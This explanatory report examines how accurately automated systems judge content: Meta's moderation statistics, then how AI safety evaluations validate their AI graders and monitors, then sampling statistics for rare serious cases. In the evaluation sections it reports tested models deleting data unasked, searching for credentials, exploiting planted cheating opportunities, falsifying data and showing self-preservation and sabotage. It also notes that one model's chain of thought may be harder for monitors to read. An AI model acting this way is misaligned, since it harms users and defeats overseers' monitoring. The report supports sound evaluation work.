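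Davy points out that people and groups also differ in their willingness to appeal. Somebody who earns money from a page will probably appeal, while a teenager may just post something else. A group that rarely appeals can have many posts wrongly removed and still have a low overturn rate. Appeals also depend on the process. Slaughter and May reports that the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given users DSA-compliant ways to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.

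Appeals are better at revealing sudden changes. Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in late 2024. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the additional removals were mistakes.

Appeals provide even less evidence about harmful posts that stay up. Someone whose threat Facebook has overlooked has no reason to complain. Another person has to see the post, report it, have the report rejected and then appeal. Facebook received 1.9 million such appeals about posts in the same six months and removed content after about 190,000 of them, or 10%. In a private group whose members all approve of a post, there may be no report at all. Finding those posts requires checking content that nobody flagged.

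Outside bodies also depend on complaints. Davies (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and that the centre described platforms in its report as systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech rules. The disputes are good evidence that such failures occur, but they can't show how common the failures are, because users chose which cases to bring.

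### Overturn rates by language

Before the new templates, Meta used the automation overturn rate as its indicator of accuracy. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. But for posts on Facebook, it was higher in each of the EU's 24 languages, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese.

The two results are compatible because the 4.1% covers everything Meta's software acted on, probably including the fake accounts it closed, whose owners seldom get them back. Facebook's software closed more than five accounts for every post it removed. The 4.1% is therefore a poor guide to how often Facebook wrongly removes posts in Italian, for which the rate was 23.1%.

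In these figures, a lack of moderators does not explain the high overturn rates in small languages well. The table combines Meta's overturn rates with the Danish centre's count of moderators for the following six months.

| Language | Overturn rate, Facebook posts | Moderators, Facebook and Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 20.6% | 2,961 |
| Portuguese | 16.5% | 1,923 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
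| Latvian | 10.2% | 2 |
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |

Three moderators cover Estonian, which has one of the lowest overturn rates. This may be because the software makes few mistakes in Estonian, because it removes little, because Estonians rarely appeal, or because reviewers miss good arguments in their appeals. The rate doesn't show which explanation is right, and knowing the right one wouldn't show whether threats in Estonian stay online.

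The newer reports could help, because Facebook and Instagram now give accuracy, precision and recall for all 24 languages. Trujillo and colleagues found much less detail in other platforms' reports. X covered seven languages, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of the Commission's public database of moderation decisions, notes that the DSA doesn't oblige platforms to report the language of the content they moderate. Researchers therefore can't easily supply the missing language data themselves.

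### Scoring a classifier against individual people

All of these figures depend on someone being able to tell whether a post breaks the rules. People often disagree about whether language is toxic or hateful, and evaluators usually use the majority's label. A classifier that matches the majority is then scored as correct, even on a comment that a large minority thinks it misjudged.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues proposed a different way to score classifiers. They estimate each annotator's stable opinion, the label that person would give most often if asked about the same comment many times. This requires knowing how often people contradict themselves, which repeated labels can show. They then remove this random inconsistency from the data, so a slip doesn't count as a difference of opinion, and compare the classifier's label with every annotator's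 stable opinion instead of with the majority label.

Suppose, for example, that 34% of annotators label a comment toxic, and that annotators contradict their own stable opinion 10% of the time. If t is the share who really consider the comment toxic, then 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.34, so t = 0.30. A classifier that labels the comment non-toxic agrees with the majority, but 30% of annotators would consider it wrong.

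On a comment toxicity task, the correction lowered the classifier's ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the drop comes from disagreement among annotators that no classifier could resolve. In the example above, no single verdict could satisfy more than 70% of the annotators. The lower score is a better predictor of how many people will object to the system's decisions, though it gives disagreement about a rude joke the same weight as disagreement about a threat.

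Later researchers tried to use the disagreement rather than only measure it. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues trained a model to predict how individual annotators would label a comment, so that a developer can choose whose opinions count. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a research competition on learning from annotators' disagreements, cites the 2021 paper. This work draws attention to an older policy choice, because a majority label also favours some people's views over others', even if nobody decided that it should.

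### Errors concentrated in particular groups

Disagreement does the most damage when the same people are always in the minority. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to label tweets with features of African American English as toxic. Classifiers trained on such labels reproduced this bias and were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as tweets by others. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its likely dialect.

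The classifiers looked accurate when compared with the biased labels because their decisions repeated the labels' errors. Even with correct labels, an overall error rate can hide bias against a dialect. Suppose 2% of posts are in a dialect, and a system wrongly removes 5% of those but only 0.5% of all other posts. Its overall rate of wrongful removals is 0.59%. If the system treated the dialect the same as other posts, the overall rate would fall to 0.5%, a change few managers would notice.

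Those classifiers are old, and large language models understand context much better, but they disagree about what counts as hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups to seven moderation systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The systems gave identical sentences markedly different scores, and the differences were larger for some groups than for others. A platform could therefore change how well it protects a particular group just by switching suppliers, though the experiment can't establish which system is right. *xList-Hate* (2026) similarly concludes from several studies that language models don't apply a single, stable notion of hate speech.

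*Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation tools removed too much speech that reclaims slurs or argues against hatred, and too little hatred expressed in coded language. Both errors can affect the same groups and partly cancel out in a count of removals, so a platform could remove roughly the right number of posts about a group while removing many of the wrong ones.

Some alarming results are weaker evidence about moderation than they seem. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) had four language models classify posts while playing different personalities. On one standard dataset, almost all of them frequently differed from the human labels in more than 70% of cases. With only two possible labels, a model that is wrong that often would do better by reversing every answer, so the models and the annotators were probably using different definitions or categories. The models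 named in the results also have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which makes them poor stand-ins for the systems that large platforms can afford.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the national police crest and showed officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it. According to the Oversight Board's decision *Colombia Police Cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer had wrongly added the image to a list of content that breaks Meta's rules on dangerous individuals and organisations, and the matching software then automatically removed copies of it.

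The software removed political criticism from many accounts because a human had made one bad decision. It worked as Meta had designed it to, and its decisions would have matched that person's perfectly.

Of the 215 people who appealed the removal of the cartoon, 98% won, yet Meta left the image on the list until the case reached the Board. Until then, the software kept removing new copies. The user who brought the case had lost an appeal to Meta, but the Board overturned the removal and called on Meta to take images off such lists quickly when many appeals succeed.

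Those 215 appeals would barely affect an overturn rate calculated over millions of removals. They stood out only when somebody grouped them by image. Meta now describes a procedure for reviewing an entry on the list again if its appeal figures look abnormal.

One case from 2022 can't show how often today's systems fail in this way, but the concern has grown with automation. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta has already replaced about half of its human moderation, and that the Oversight Board worries about systematic errors affecting millions of people. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but different reviewers often make different ones.

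### Meta's case for newer AI

Meta's strongest evidence, however, suggests that AI can outperform human reviewers. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that, in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, newer AI systems caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, all of which review teams had missed. User reports of accounts impersonating celebrities fell by 80%.

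The first result is impressive because improving on one of these measures usually worsens the other, so a system that improves on both is better at telling violations from harmless posts. The average gains are much smaller. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the 13% reduction in errors and 10% increase in violations found that Meta cites in its defence come from internal tests.

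Meta gives no sample sizes for the solicitation test and doesn't report how many violations both the AI and the people missed. Catching twice as many could mean going from 10% of violations to 20%, or from 45% to 90%. Meta compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, which is a sensible standard but can't reveal mistakes those reviewers share with the AI. The drop in impersonation reports is stronger evidence because the reports come from users, not from Meta's own labels.

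Meta also credits language models with a fall in nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. This measure, called prevalence, may be the best evidence because it is meant to include violations that the platform failed to remove. However, Meta announced in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence too, and that its next reports would reflect this, so part of the fall could come from the change in measurement. Meta has previously attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. If similar models now remove the posts and label the samples, a violation that both overlook will count as harmless.

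## How AI safety evaluations validate their automated graders

AI developers, like large platforms, have far more material to judge than people can read. A safety evaluation puts a model through hundreds or thousands of simulated situations to measure how often it lies, helps with a crime or exceeds its permissions. An AI grader counts these cases, and the evidence that its counts are correct is often a single agreement or correlation figure from a small human-labelled sample.

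### From transcripts to a score

Anthropic released Petri, a free testing tool, in October 2025. A researcher first describes a situation in a few sentences, such as a company whose AI assistant comes across evidence of wrongdoing. An AI model called the auditor then plays the users and simulates the tools, while the model under test responds over many turns. Finally, an AI grader reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the current version, which Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents, the grader scores each quality from 1 to 10 and justifies each score in writing.

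Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a test with 181 situations. Two auditors ran each situation once, which produced 362 transcripts per model, and three graders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every transcript. The paper reports each quality as an average on a scale from 0 to 1. An average of 0.02 could come from seven transcripts that got the worst score or from 72 that each scored 0.1, and the first pattern would be far more worrying. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many situations tempt a model to misbehave.

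Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the company's main alignment test, each model goes through 2,300 sessions, and a grader scores about 30 qualities. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, while its report on Mythos 5.1 describes that model as a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour. Small differences like these are only meaningful if the grader is about equally accurate on both models.

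*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a second Anthropic tool, measures one behaviour at a time. It uses AI models to invent situations that might provoke the behaviour, run them, and grade each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. For the tool's release, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, with 300 transcripts for each model and behaviour pair. Claude Opus 4.1 graded all 19,200 transcripts.

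### Forty transcripts and one correlation

To validate the grader, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 AI models score the same transcripts. They compared each model's scores with the human labels using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both raters rank the transcripts in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

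With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92, so the grader clearly agrees substantially with people. But the transcripts cover 12 behaviours, and three or four for each is too few to tell whether the grader recognises sabotage as well as it recognises flattery. Even if the transcripts had been divided evenly among the 16 models in the benchmark, each model would have had only two or three.

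Because correlation ignores constant shifts, a grader that scored every transcript two points too low could still have a correlation of 1 with human scores, but it would no longer count transcripts that people rated 7 or 8 as misbehaviour. Gupta and colleagues looked for this problem by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Claude and the human labellers agreed most consistently on low and high scores. The researchers also reread the few transcripts that either Claude or the labellers had rated low and the other had rated high. They found no systematic error; some transcripts were full of jargon, and others were borderline. This was a sensible check, but a handful of cases can't show much about whether Claude tends to score higher or lower than people. If there were four such disagreements, all four would be in the same direction one time in eight by chance alone.

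The researchers improved the grader's instructions by studying mistakes that Claude models made. They acknowledge that this probably helped Claude's results. They labelled the 40 transcripts only after settling the instructions, so they did not tune the grader on the transcripts used to test it.

Their other test needed no human labels. They instructed models to display ten unusual behaviours, one at a time, and checked whether Bloom scored the altered models higher than the normal ones. It did for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. Because the researchers knew what they had told each model to do, the test is good evidence that Bloom detects frequent misbehaviour. But each test had only 50 transcripts per model, so it is weaker evidence about something a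 model does once in a thousand conversations.

### What other evaluations report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, counts misbehaviour by severity. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo in simulation the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. An AI monitor then assigned each attempt a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor assigned level 3 to 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, and level 4 to none.

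These counts are more informative than an average score. The card also reports that flags for searching for credentials became more frequent with Astra, an increase that the overall improvement would otherwise have hidden. But the section with the counts doesn't give a rate of agreement between the monitor and human reviewers on these tasks. It says that OpenAI tests the monitor on synthetic cases, and that any level 4 flag outside those tests has been a false alarm. Reviewing flags is a good way to find false alarms, but it cannot find severe actions that the monitor missed.

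Having people label a few dozen randomly chosen tasks from this set wouldn't help much either. The monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's attempts at level 3, so a random sample of 40 would include none of the flagged attempts more than 97% of the time. The monitor and the human reviewers could agree on all 40 without anyone having tested the monitor on a severe case.

Some benchmarks compare AI graders only with one another. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used trick questions to make a small model fail, and three AI graders decided whether each failure was real. Any two graders agreed on 80% to 87% of the responses, yet kappa was between −0.05 and −0.11. The published percentages fit 30 responses, the size of the study's pilot, rather than the 45 it states. On those 30, the graders cast seven votes to pass a response, and no two graders passed the same one. They agreed so often only because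 nearly every response was a failure. Khandelwal points this out and recommends reporting disagreement by category, which ranged from 0% for reasoning questions to 33% for instruction-following questions.

The table below compares these evaluations with a study of replies to people with psychosis.

| Evaluation | Human-labelled sample | Agreement with people | Mix of labels | Severity | Direction of errors |
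|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 40 transcripts | Correlation of 0.86 | Diagram of low, medium and high scores | Strength of the behaviour, from 1 to 10 | Large disagreements reread, no pattern found |
| Petri 2.0 | None reported | None reported | Not applicable | Average scores from 0 to 1 | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra coding simulation | None reported | None reported | Number of flags by severity | Levels 0 to 4 | False alarms at level 4, no count of misses |
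| AdversaBench | None | None, only between graders | 90% to 97% failures | Not graded | Share of passes for each grader |
| Psychosis study | 64 replies, 448 judgements | Kappa of 0.56 to 0.75 | Mostly "no" expected | Not graded | Not reported |

*What each publication reports in its main text about checking the grader.*

None of the five reports what share of the most harmful cases its grader missed, with people's verdicts as the reference standard.

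### Replies to people with psychosis

A breakdown by criterion can reveal weaknesses that an overall figure hides. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) rewrote clinical case descriptions as 16 messages from people with delusions or hallucinations, and four chatbots replied to each. Two people then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it confirmed the delusion or failed to recommend professional help. Their kappa was 0.80, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

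Three AI graders answered the same questions. Their agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, slightly below Gemini alone. On individual criteria, however, kappa for the three graders ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

The graders did best at judging whether a reply failed to recommend professional help. Gemini matched the human consensus perfectly on this question, and the majority vote reached a kappa of 0.97. Its lowest kappa, 0.34, was for judging whether a reply embellished the delusion or gave advice that fitted it. Reese and colleagues find the first result promising because they consider a referral arguably the most important part of a safe reply.

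Embellishment could be at least as dangerous, though. One of the 16 messages is from a person who carries a knife for protection and hears voices telling them to kill if necessary. Another user wrote that green shadows were trying to kill them, and a Llama model advised building a protective barrier, which "could be a physical or metaphysical barrier". Reese and colleagues warn that such advice could lead to isolation or physical harm. If a reply recommends a doctor but also suggests ways to fend off the imagined enemies, it passes the question that the graders answer best and fails the one they answer worst.

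The low kappa doesn't show whether the graders missed embellishment or flagged it where people did not. Developers who rely on a grader need to know which, because only missed embellishment lets a dangerous chatbot pass. Some of the disagreement may also come from the human labels, because embellishment is hard to define and neither rater had clinical training.

An overall kappa can exaggerate a grader's ability when it combines questions with very different rates of "yes" answers. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 90% of replies on one question and for 10% on another. A grader that answers "yes" at random at those rates has a kappa of 0 on each question. When the two questions are pooled, it agrees with people 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.64. Gemini's perfect score on referrals shows that it did much more than guess at these rates, but a pooled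 kappa of 0.75 is still weak evidence of how well it graded the hardest question.

### Picking the best grader from a small test

A small test can also make a grader look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tests ten graders on 100 pairs of answers, and the best one picks the same answer as the experts 60 times. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, so it barely excludes the 50% expected from guessing. Choosing the highest of ten scores also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. If all ten graders had guessed, the best would typically have scored about 58%.

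If a newer model scored 50% on the same pairs, the evaluator couldn't conclude that it was a worse grader, because a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. In the Bloom test, Claude Opus 4.1's correlation of 0.86 was also the highest of 11 on only 40 transcripts, so it may be somewhat inflated.

### Style and other sources of bias

A grader that performs well on one set of responses can do worse on another with the same content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) studied AI graders that decide whether a response is harmful. The graders missed more harmful responses when only their style changed.

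AI models write in different styles, so a grader validated on one model may be less accurate on another, which can make comparisons between them misleading. Suppose a developer validates a grader on blunt responses and then trains the next model to be warm and cautious. If the grader misses more harm in polite responses, the measured rate of violations will fall even if the new model gives out just as much dangerous information. The old agreement figure would not reveal the problem because it was measured only on blunt responses.

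*Skewed Score* (2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, proposes a statistical framework for finding biases in AI graders. The framework estimates how scores depend on who did the grading and on features of the response, such as its length or the model that wrote it. For example, if people give long and short answers similar scores but an AI grader gives long ones an extra point, the framework attributes that point to the grader and estimates the uncertainty in its size. It can also test whether a grader favours models from its own family.

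An analysis like this is more useful than an overall agreement rate because it estimates the direction and size of an error. It still depends on researchers choosing the right features and collecting enough human scores. If people are also lenient towards polite responses, comparing the AI's scores with theirs won't expose that bias.

Some researchers try to avoid favouritism when they choose their graders. Reese and colleagues used none of the four chatbots under test as a grader, and Petri 2.0 combined graders from three companies. In Bloom's benchmark, by contrast, a Claude model graded the tested models, which included other Claude models.

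### How a grader can reverse a comparison

One-directional errors don't necessarily put two models in the wrong order. Collot and colleagues, who recommend balanced accuracy for choosing graders, express the rate that a grader measures as

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

If the grader has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate for both models, the second measured rate can be subtracted from the first to give

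measured difference = (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × true difference

A grader that misses 80% of violations and never raises a false alarm shrinks the measured difference between two models' violation rates to a fifth of its true size. Given enough transcripts, it still ranks the models correctly. Apart from chance, a grader that is better than guessing can reverse the ranking only if its error rates differ between the models.

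In the following invented example, the grader recognises misbehaviour much less often in Model A, perhaps because of its style.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious violations | 40 | 20 |
| Share that the grader catches | 30% | 90% |
| Violations reported | 12 | 18 |

Model A commits twice as many serious violations as the other model but appears safer. The grader makes 30 mistakes in 20,000 transcripts, so it would agree with a perfect human reviewer 99.85% of the time. If the true violation rates were 40% and 20% and the grader caught the same share of each model's violations, the ranking would still be reversed, but agreement would be only 85%, and somebody would be more likely to investigate.

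False alarms can also reverse the ranking of two models when violations are rare. Suppose the grader catches every violation but wrongly flags 0.1% of Model A's harmless transcripts and 0.5% of Model B's. It then reports about 50 violations for A and 70 for B, even though A has more, and its agreement rate is still 99.7%. If the true violation rates were 40% for A and 20% for B, these false alarms would hardly change the result.

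OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol involves rates this low. The difference between 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If false alarms were equally common for both models, they would make Astra's relative improvement look smaller than it is. The greater concern is that the monitor may have caught a smaller share of Astra's severe actions than of Sol's. Leaving false alarms aside, Sol would be the safer model if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were less than 47% of its rate for Sol. This would be the case if, for example, it caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but less than 42% of Astra's.

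OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by examining each model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. In separate tests, OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be because Astra is harder to monitor.

Misbehaviour that the grader missed probably doesn't explain the whole 53% reduction in severe flags. OpenAI reports that many highly destructive actions are recognisable without the chain of thought, and other tests found much larger differences between Astra and Sol. When OpenAI planted an opportunity to cheat in very hard hacking tasks, Sol tried to exploit it in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. A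 grader would have to miss almost all of Astra's misbehaviour to create gaps that large. Astra is therefore probably better behaved than Sol in the situations OpenAI tested, but the 53% figure does not measure precisely how much better.

### The case for a single figure

Developers have practical reasons to validate a grader with one number. Collot and colleagues point out that two numbers can fail to settle which grader to choose, since one may have higher sensitivity and another higher specificity. They also note that rare violations are costly to collect, so a detailed breakdown may rest on very few cases.

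In a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, Collot and colleagues chose among three graders for comparing five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best grader 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. But each simulated grader had the same error rates for all five models, so the kind of reversal described above could not occur. The true violation rates were between 1% and 50%, far above the rate of severe flags in OpenAI's test. The simulation supports using balanced accuracy to choose a grader, but it is weak evidence that the chosen grader will rank two models correctly when serious violations are rare and the models write differently. Collot and colleagues recommend including responses from several models in the human-labelled set to capture biases towards particular models. Reporting results separately for each model would show whether the grader has such a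 bias.

Anthropic makes a more modest case for Petri's scores, calling them reductive but arguing that even coarse measurements help researchers decide what to investigate. It says the tool is most valuable when people also read the transcripts carefully. For example, when Anthropic made the test situations more realistic while developing Petri 2.0, several models scored lower on taking drastic action without being asked. Researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had probably just overlooked the opportunity to misbehave, because it now appeared later in the conversation and among more mundane material. From the scores alone, the change could have looked like better behaviour.

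## Sampling and estimation when serious cases are rare

To measure how often an AI misses serious cases, evaluators need serious cases that people have labeled, but a simple random sample contains very few. If 1% of cases are serious, a random sample of 500 will include about five. Suppose the X-ray AI from the first section catches two of them. Its estimated sensitivity is 40%, which matches its true sensitivity, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 77%. A sample this small can also make a weak AI look perfect, because an AI that misses 20% of serious cases would still catch all five about a third of the time.

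### The rule of three

If an AI misses none of the n serious cases in a test, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, an estimate known as the rule of three. With 30 serious cases, that limit is about 10%. An AI that misses 10% of serious cases gets 30 in a row right with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Statisticians usually rule out only miss rates that would make a result with no misses less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for the miss rate r gives a value close to 3/n.

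To show that an AI misses fewer than 1% of serious cases, evaluators need to test it on about 300 serious cases if it misses none, or about 470 if it misses one. If 1% of cases are serious, they would have to label about 30,000 random cases to find 300 serious ones.

Perfect agreement on a small sample is weak evidence when serious cases are rare. If 1% of cases are serious, a random sample of 30 would contain none about 74% of the time. Arawjo (2026) writes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that 100% agreement on 30 samples "raises more questions than it answers". Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the labelled set, one miss and one false alarm, so that the calculation doesn't treat the AI as infallible.

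### Checking only what the AI flagged

Reviewing only an AI's flags takes much less work than reviewing everything. In the X-ray example, radiologists would have to check only 139 images, but they would find none of the 60 misses, which are all among the 9,861 images that the AI did not flag. Verification bias arises when the AI's verdict influences which cases people check.

A small audit of the unflagged images helps only if the evaluators weight the results. In a random audit of 500 unflagged images, radiologists would find about three of the 60 misses. If the evaluators added these to the 40 dangerous images that the AI flagged without weighting them, the AI would seem to have caught 40 of 43, or 93%. But each audited image represents about 20 unflagged ones, so the three misses represent about 59, and the AI has caught 40 of about 99 dangerous images, or 40%.

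Even the weighted estimate is imprecise. Three misses in 500 images are compatible with about 20 to 170 misses among all the unflagged ones, which puts the AI's sensitivity between 19% and 67%. The radiologists also have about a 4% chance of finding no misses. By the rule of three, a clean audit of 500 would still be compatible with up to 59 misses (0.6% of the unflagged images), which is almost exactly the number the AI actually missed.

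### Stratified sampling

With stratified sampling, evaluators can get many more serious cases from the same number of labels. They divide the cases into groups, called strata, sample some groups more heavily than others, and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards.

The evaluators first define severity levels, such as "needs treatment within the hour", "needs treatment today" and "can wait". Since they don't know the severity of an unlabelled image, they group images using information they already have, such as the symptoms on the referral form or the AI's score. They then sample a larger share of the images in groups likely to contain serious or uncertain cases. The radiologists receive the images in mixed order and see neither the AI's verdict nor the group, because either could bias their judgement. Finally, the evaluators weight each label by the number of images it represents.

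Suppose 861 of the unflagged images have a borderline AI score or worrying symptoms on the form, and 54 of the 60 misses are among them. The other six misses are among the remaining 9,000 unflagged images. Radiologists label all the flagged images, a third of the 861, and 213 of the 9,000. The table shows a typical result.

| Group | Images | Labelled | Images per label | Dangerous images found | Estimated total |
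|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 139 | 139 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Unflagged but suspicious | 861 | 287 | 3 | 18 | 54 |
| All others | 9,000 | 213 | about 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 639 | | 58 | 94 |

The radiologists find 58 dangerous images, whereas a random sample of 639 images would contain about six. With 58, the evaluators can start to see which kinds of emergency the AI overlooks. They estimate that the AI caught 40 of 94 dangerous images, or 43%, close to the true rate of 40%.

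Without the weights, the AI would seem to have caught 40 of 58 dangerous images, or 69%, and the agreement rate would be 82% instead of 98.5%. Collot and colleagues warn that oversampling a rare class distorts the mix of cases, and the weights correct for this.

This sample can show that an AI is unsafe more easily than it can show that one is safe. Finding 18 misses in 287 suspicious images implies at least about 34 among all 861, so the AI's sensitivity is unlikely to exceed 54%. The 213 images sampled from the largest group contained no misses, but there could still be up to 127 among that group's 9,000 images. A hospital with a much better AI would need to label many more images from that group to show that it contains few missed emergencies. A single miss among the 213 would count as 42 and lower the estimated sensitivity from 43% to 29%.

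### Choosing cases by the AI's score

Evaluators often form the groups from the AI's score alone, because every case has one. This works well if most of the AI's misses have borderline scores, but it fails if the AI is confidently wrong, for example about a kind of tumour absent from its training data.

Suppose instead that six of the misses in the example were among the 861 suspicious images and 54 were among the 9,000 others. With the same sampling plan, radiologists would typically find two of the six, and more than a quarter of the time they would find none of the 54. If they found two of the six and none of the 54, the evaluators would estimate that the AI had missed only six dangerous images and had a sensitivity of 87%.

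A second AI from another company may catch some of the errors the first AI made with confidence, unless it tends to make the same ones. Symptoms and later diagnoses are safer clues because they don't depend on any AI's judgement. Evaluators also need a random sample of the cases that look harmless, which can reveal errors nobody thought to look for.

### Correcting the measured rate

Sometimes evaluators want to know how common violations are, not which cases contain them. The previous section gave a formula for the rate that a grader measures, given the true rate and the grader's errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves it for the true rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

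true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 3% of transcripts and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The estimated true rate of serious cases is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%, which means about two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

This estimate is only as good as the figure for specificity.

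| Specificity | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

*Corrected violation rate when the grader flags 3% of transcripts.*

A change of one percentage point in specificity affects the estimate more than a change of 20 points in sensitivity. If people had labelled 200 transcripts as harmless and the grader had wrongly flagged four of them, the confidence interval for specificity would run from 95.0% to 99.2%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to 2.8%.

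Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that takes all of this uncertainty into account. Let p be the observed rate, θ the true rate and n the number of cases the AI graded. People have also labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ serious cases to measure the grader's errors. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

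When the violation rate θ is about 1%, uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters, because its variance is multiplied by θ², which is about one ten-thousandth. The factor for specificity is close to 1. With 200 labels of each kind in the example, specificity contributes about 700 times as much to the variance as sensitivity. To estimate θ to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 4,800 harmless transcripts, even if the AI graded an unlimited number.

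Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, for instance ten labels of each kind, and then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible. In this example, that means labelling about 27 harmless transcripts for every serious one. This division works well for estimating how common violations are, but it includes too few serious transcripts to estimate well what share of violations the grader misses. An evaluator who needs both estimates has to collect enough labels of both kinds.

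Kim and colleagues faced this problem when they corrected the overlap between peer reviewers' criticisms. Their grader got three wrong of the 94 pairs they used to measure its specificity, so its false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%. Whenever the observed overlap was below 3.2%, the correction gave a negative number, which they replaced with zero. Their confidence intervals included the uncertainty about the grader's errors.

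The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on the labelled cases and on the cases to be corrected. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, as long as the grader's error rates for right and wrong answers stay the same. If those rates were the same across models, a developer could measure them once and use them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on two models' answers to exam questions. The correction worked fairly well in mathematics, but in biology the graders were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's, and correcting with shared error rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

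Labelling a separate sample for each model avoids this mistake but requires more labelling. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method that allows a grader's error rates to differ between groups of responses. Fiedler also warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, because the formula divides by that quantity.

### Prediction-powered inference

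Prediction-powered inference combines many AI verdicts with a few human labels and doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The AI grades every case, and people label a random subset. The evaluator subtracts the human rate from the AI's rate in the subset to estimate the AI's error, then subtracts that error from the AI's rate for all cases.

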